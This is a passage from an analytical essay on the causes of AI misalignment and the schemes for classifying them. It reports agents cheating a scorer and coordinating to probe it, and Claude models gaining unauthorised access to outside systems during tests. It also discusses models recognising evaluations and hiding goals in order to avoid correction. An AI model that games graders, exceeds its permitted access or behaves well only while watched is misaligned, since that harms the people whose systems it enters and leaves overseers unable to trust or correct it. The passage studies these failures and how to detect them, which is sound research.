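Misgeneralised values are also consistent with the evidence. Another heading in OpenAI's report describes persistence as valuable but able to amplify misalignment. Rewarding an agent for not giving up may be right when every task has an honest solution, but the agent that set up the message board had concluded that its task had none. Some agents also deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not normally do this, unless it expected to fail anyway.

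The most plausible explanation is that training rewarded some cheating and also taught persistence that carried over to tasks with no honest solution. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer then gave them a reason to look for information elsewhere.

OpenAI could test this explanation by telling some agents exactly how the scorer works, in a securely isolated copy of the evaluation. If they stopped investigating the scorer but still cheated, the false belief would explain the attack but not the cheating. OpenAI could also retrain a model on the same tasks with graders that reject cheats and give credit for reporting that a task is impossible. A large drop in cheating would suggest that the old reward had encouraged it.

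The investigators could not run such experiments on the main model involved, an unreleased system that OpenAI had deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all their data covered a single week. The Decoder reported that METR had previously called for investigations, preferably by independent researchers, into the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

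Missing information may explain more of what happened in another group of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

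*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. To test this explanation, Anthropic could put Claude in a closed simulation with convincing signs that the systems were real. If Claude carried on, the false information could not fully explain its behaviour. If it stopped, missing information would be a better explanation, though Claude might also stop because it expected someone to be watching.

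### Whether present methods can rule misalignment out

Showing that a model has no serious misalignment is harder than explaining a failure that has already happened. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment.

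Four independent kinds of evidence could make a strong case that a model is aligned. Suppose each is five times as likely to appear if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. Together, they would reduce a 10% chance of misalignment, or odds of 1 to 9, to odds of 1 to 5,625. But if all four depended on the same tests and a misaligned model could recognise those tests, they might count as only one piece of evidence, which would reduce the odds to 1 to 45. The strength of the real evidence is probably somewhere in between. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

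METR reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

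The review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. More broadly, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

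Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A more capable model with the same test results would therefore need a new assessment.

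## Other classifications and disputes over the boundaries

Researchers disagree about what belongs on a list of possible causes of alignment failure. Some of these disagreements are only about terminology, but others affect which remedy a developer would try.

### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known alternative to the three-source classification. It defines outer alignment as a match between the training objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment as a match between the learned system's own objective and the training objective. Failures of outer and inner alignment correspond closely to misspecified and misgeneralised values, respectively.

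Their idea of inner alignment is narrower. It applies only to a learned system that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on some objective. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. In their example, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may head for the red objects instead. This is an inner alignment failure if the agent plans routes to red things, but not if it has only picked up a habit of turning towards red.

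Either way, the obvious repair is to train with doors of other colours. The distinction matters more for predicting how serious the failure could become, because a system that plans can find new ways to pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. The scheme has no category for communication limits.

Alex Turner, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), objects to using the division as a plan for building safe AI. Such a plan would capture what people want in a training objective, train an AI on it, and make the AI care only about that objective. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises his objection that every step contains an unnecessary assumption or a serious and unnecessary difficulty. Kutasov and colleagues' results with Claude fit this view, since stories and advice improved the model's behaviour without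 a complete formula for human values. But the division remains useful for diagnosis, because a grader that rewards cheating still needs correcting.

### Two sources or seven

Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan lists two sources of misalignment, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. Both are properties of the system, so in principle developers can find them by examining it. The scheme does not cover cases like the funeral joke, in which the model lacked a fact.

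The plan also describes how the two sources could combine with better planning ability to produce deceptive alignment, in which a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal its developers don't want and undermines human control to achieve it. Google DeepMind is least sure about the step in which misgeneralisation would produce such a goal, and rates it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

A taxonomy posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 has seven kinds of misalignment, two outer and five inner. In one outer kind, training for ability overrides training for alignment. In the other, the feedback fails to reward exactly what the developers intended, perhaps because a grader lacked time or knowledge. The inner kinds are:

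- **Overfit:** the system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goals do not. More training examples or a smaller model may help.
- **Underfit:** the system misbehaves even in training, perhaps too subtly for anyone to notice. A larger model or longer training may help.
- **Perfect-correlate:** the system pursues something that always accompanied the reward, such as the output of one particular file.
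- **Gradient:** the process that adjusts the system's weights pushes it towards the wrong goal.
- **Precocious:** partway through training, the system acquires a goal that reaches beyond training, realises that this goal is unwanted, and behaves well so that nobody corrects it.

This finer division exposes two weaknesses in the idea of misgeneralised values. Underfit misalignment can occur under a correct specification, but it can appear even in familiar situations. Wider training might not repair precocious misalignment, because a system protecting a hidden goal would behave well in every training situation. Developers would have to prevent such a goal from forming or find it by other means.

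### Objectives, information and principals

LaCroix sorts misalignment along three axes: how well the system's objective captures the true one, how much people can observe and verify about the system, and whose interests count. The first axis, objectives, corresponds to outer alignment. LaCroix also matches the second, information, to inner alignment, arguing that a system may go wrong on new data because people cannot observe or interpret its internal state.

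That match is loose, because the single information axis covers cases whose remedies have little in common. If researchers had been able to read in the CoinRun agent's network that it was not heading for the coin, they would have known about the wrong goal sooner, but the agent would have kept it until they retrained it. The model that joked at a funeral needed a fact and no retraining. The principals axis is a more valuable addition, because none of the three sources covers conflicts between people.

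### Capability and cooperation

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study cases where several people each delegate their decisions to their own AI agent. They separate control failures, between a person and that person's agent, from cooperation failures among the agents. Each kind can result from conflicting preferences or a lack of ability, which gives four measures. They prove that any one of these can take any value while the other three stay fixed.

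In their example, two self-driving cars each have exactly the same preferences as their own passenger. Each car chooses between a motorway and a beachfront road, and either road gets congested if both cars take it. The table gives one passenger's payoff.

| This car's route | Other car takes the motorway | Other car takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3 | 6 |
| Beachfront | 2 | 0 |

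The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the motorway, each passenger would average 4. Both passengers therefore do worse than they could, even though both cars are perfectly aligned with their passengers and choose as well as they can. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in other games this loss can be almost as large as the difference between the worst and best results.

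The scheme shows that aligning every agent with its own principal is not enough. It is less useful for choosing how to retrain an agent, because a wrong reward and a misgeneralised goal both appear as a difference in preferences. It also leaves out private information.

The next table shows roughly where each scheme puts the three sources.

| Scheme | Misspecified values | Misgeneralised values | Communication limits | What else it covers |
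|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer and inner alignment | Outer | Inner, if the system is an optimiser | Left out | Optimisers that arise unintended |
| Google DeepMind's plan | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralisation | Classed as mistakes | Misuse and slow social harms |
| Three axes | Objectives | Information | Information | Conflict among principals |
| LessWrong taxonomy | Two outer kinds | Most of the inner kinds | Only what graders lack | Developers with wrong intentions |
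| Delegation games | Different preferences | Different preferences | Left out | Ability and cooperation |

### Whether misgeneralisation is a failure to specify

If the designers of CoinRun had moved the coin during training, the agent would probably have learned to go after it. Misgeneralised values could therefore be classed as a result of badly specified training rather than as a separate source. A commenter on the LessWrong taxonomy raised this issue by arguing that gradient misalignment is really a kind of outer misalignment. The taxonomy's author replied that, by the same reasoning, any inner misalignment is a failure to specify the right training. The author thought it more meaningful to ask whether the objective departs from the intention or the system departs from the objective.

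*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023) disputes even the classification of the CoinRun case. It suggests that a higher reward for reaching the coin quickly might have taught the agent the right goal, or that the learning algorithm may have settled on one strategy too early. The repair test still suggests misgeneralised values. In training, a speed bonus would have rewarded an agent that ran to the end just as much as one that sought the coin, whereas moving the coin in a few levels worked without any change to the reward. A learning algorithm that gave the coin more weight might also have worked, but that too would be a repair for misgeneralised values, because it changes which goal the agent tends to learn from the same rewards.

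The same post includes a harder case, a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders used a flaw in the simulated physics to get rid of a ramp that the seekers needed. Either correcting the physics or penalising the trick would have stopped this, so the repair test doesn't identify a single cause. But the training rewarded something the designers didn't want, which is enough to call the values misspecified, and the designers can choose whichever repair is easier.

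The post's approach is to list every root cause of a failure rather than put the failure in one category. A commenter objected that such a list doesn't divide the alignment problem into parts whose solutions would together solve the whole. This matters little for diagnosing one failure, but a research programme needs such a division.

The boundary is less clear when people supply the rewards, because nobody has written down what they would reward in situations that never arose. In *Pop quiz* (2023), Rohin Shah, the lead author of the paper on goal misgeneralisation and of Google DeepMind's plan, describes presenting two scenarios to more than ten alignment researchers. In the first, an AI writes changes to a program and earns a reward when programmers approve them. The programmers judge every change correctly during training, but once the AI is in use, it forces people to spend all day approving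 useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment.

The second scenario only adds a detail to the first, which is that the AI wrote useful changes in training only to trick the programmers. Almost all the researchers called this inner misalignment. But if the first scenario is clearly inner misalignment once this detail is added, it cannot be clearly outer misalignment without it.

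The reward could stand for either "write useful changes" or "get changes approved", and the two never differed in training. A commenter on *Pop quiz* pointed out that a reward the programmers would have given in a situation that never arose cannot have influenced the system. This is a good reason to look only at the rewards they actually gave. All of those went to useful changes, so both scenarios are cases of misgeneralised values.

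"Good feedback" could also mean rewarding useful work only when the system does it for the right reasons, and by that standard the feedback in the second scenario was bad. Ngo (2022) accepts in *Outer vs inner misalignment* that the boundary may move in this way. If developers learn to reward a network's internal activations as well as its actions, some inner failures will become outer ones, which Ngo thinks would make them easier to fix. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends stating in advance which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process.

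Shah concludes that people should stop trying to sort every failure into outer and inner, although CoinRun and the boat that circled for power-ups are clear cases. He would rather discuss the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data, and the information the model has that its overseers lack. These topics are close to the three sources, so he objects mainly to forcing each failure into one category. Ngo suggests judging mixed cases by how much developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. If correcting a few examples would have been enough, the failure is clearly an outer one.

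### Whether missing information is misalignment

Some researchers define alignment by what a system is trying to do. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) cites one such definition from Paul Christiano, under which the watering machine with no sensor is aligned but badly informed. In *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's book, Nyrup (2026) would also reserve the term "value alignment" for problems with objectives. Problems with information would then belong to a broader class of problems that arise whenever people delegate tasks to AI.

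Either use of the word is defensible, as long as nobody assumes that a system "aligned" in the narrow sense is sure to produce good results. A developer who treats alignment as finished once the goal is right may never give the system a way to ask about the funeral.

Nyrup also doubts the analogy with economics. A mechanic knows his own skill and effort better than the car owner does, but an AI system may have no access to information about its own behaviour or abilities. An assistant can report which kind of code it has, but it may only be able to guess whether it will handle an unfamiliar task well, so the user has to rely on tests.

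Korinek and Balwit divide the process into three steps: the principal works out her goals, she conveys them to the agent, and the agent turns them into actions. The first step is a useful addition, because people often don't know what they want. To illustrate the second, they describe a man on his way to a party at 11 p.m. who tells his phone to "call Jon". The phone wakes his boss instead of calling his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan". The phone had access to the time and the contact list, so this looks more like a lack of ability than a lack of information. If the man had two friends called Jon, even a very capable assistant might have to ask which one he meant.

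### Conflict among principals

All the failures described so far, except the congestion involving the two cars, concern an agent and its own principal. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which is alignment with the goals of a system's operator, from social alignment, which also takes account of everyone else the system affects.

In their example, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and the system makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed its operator, and he can repair the objective. If he doesn't care, the system has achieved direct alignment but not social alignment. He could make the same technical repair, but he has no reason to unless laws, customers or social pressure give him one.

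Telling the system to serve everybody doesn't settle the matter either, because people may have no consistent collective preference. Condorcet showed this in 1785. Suppose three people rank options A, B and C as follows:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a majority would prefer a different option whichever one the system picks. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no general method of combining people's rankings avoids such problems, except letting one person decide everything.

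Korinek and Balwit therefore propose a more modest standard. Nearly everyone may agree that A is better than both B and C, even if they disagree on how to rank B and C. A socially aligned system never goes against widely shared rankings, such as a preference for saving lives. Where people disagree, the standard leaves it to politics and law to settle the matter or let individuals choose. Larger groups agree on less, so the standard gives less guidance for them.

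LaCroix goes further and argues that alignment is primarily a socio-political problem, which institutions must manage continuously because nobody can solve it permanently. Safety regulators and liability rules can influence which objectives companies choose. Audits and incident reports can spread information that would otherwise stay with the developers, and public consultation can widen the range of people whose interests count. LaCroix expects managing alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect more people. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was comparatively easy to align because it has a precise task and few people have a direct stake in it.

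The example of the two cars supports the view that conflict among principals is a separate source of alignment failure. Better rewards, wider training and better communication between each passenger and car would all leave the cars in the same traffic jam. If the payoffs are money, a rule could help by requiring anyone who takes the motorway to pay 2 to the other passenger. If the cars then split up, the one on the motorway gets 6 − 2 = 4 and the one on the beachfront gets 2 + 2 = 4. Either car would get less by switching to the other's route, so neither has a reason to switch.

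But the rule would not correct a car that misunderstood its passenger, and no institution can make the watering machine accurate unless someone retrains it. Calling alignment primarily a matter of governance therefore goes too far. LaCroix makes a similar point about fair procedures. Even if everyone accepts how a society chose an objective, the written version of it may still be wrong, and people may be unable to check what the system does.

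LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure how misaligned a system is with a sufficiently complex objective, because a reliable measure would give developers a better proxy. This doesn't follow, because a measure can be reliable until developers train against it. For example, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch cheating well as long as its verdict isn't part of the reward.

Nyrup accepts that some conflicts fit LaCroix's scheme. For example, the users and owners of an online platform delegate tasks to the same system, and it serves them unequally. But LaCroix also includes harm to people who have delegated nothing. Nyrup's counterexample is a child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for computer chips. Part of this grave injustice is that the child had no say in any of the delegation. Nyrup is right that calling her a principal explains little. The child's case belongs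 with the effects on outsiders that Korinek and Balwit discuss, and labour law is a more suitable remedy for it than a better objective.

### Whether principal-agent models fit AI

Economists developed principal-agent models for people, who already have goals, whereas developers have to give an AI system its goals. Korinek and Balwit think aligning people and aligning AI are more alike than this difference suggests, because parents and military leaders try to change what people want, and programmers often have to work around the limits of the tools they inherit.

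Holmström's approach takes an AI system's bias as fixed. This suits a business that buys a finished system and can only limit what it does, but it leaves out a developer's most important option, which is to reduce the bias itself.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an AI agent's actions can depart from what its principal wants, even though the agent has no desire for leisure or a bigger office. If a company tells a support agent to "resolve tickets quickly", the agent may close them unresolved. Another agent may rely on a vendor's web page that its principal would have rejected. The principal still has to pay for monitoring and bear any loss that monitoring doesn't prevent.

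Contracts are harder to apply to AI agents. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it, and proposes measuring that response instead of assuming it. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) defends the assumption that AI agents maximise their payment minus the cost of the work, but concedes that this partly conflates the agents with the companies that provide them.

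The assumption is reasonable for the companies. A provider that charges by the amount of text may be tempted to run a cheaper model than the customer expects, and a contract that pays for results can reduce that temptation. But the provider's new incentive affects the system's goals only through further training, which can again go wrong because of a faulty reward or misgeneralisation.

Many models also assume that the principal knows what kinds of agent she might face. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) relaxes the related assumption that both sides have the same beliefs about how the world works. Its principal learns what the agent believes by offering a series of contracts. She still needs to know how the world really works and have a finite list of the beliefs the agent might hold. The method could fail if an AI system's beliefs are not on that list, just as an assistance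 game fails when nobody has listed the relevant goal.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) replies to two more objections. The first is that better technology will make AI systems fully observable and so remove the information gap. The paper answers that people could see a system's internal states and still fail to infer its intentions. The second objection is that people cannot design working incentives for AI. The paper answers that they can restrict which outcomes are possible as well as offer rewards.

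Restrictions are the safer choice for AI because they don't depend on what the agent values. An assistant that cannot issue refunds above £50 will stay within that limit whether or not it cares about money. The best size for a limit is less certain. Davidson and his co-author warn that results in this field depend heavily on the details of each model, so a limit that suits refunds may be wrong for repairs.
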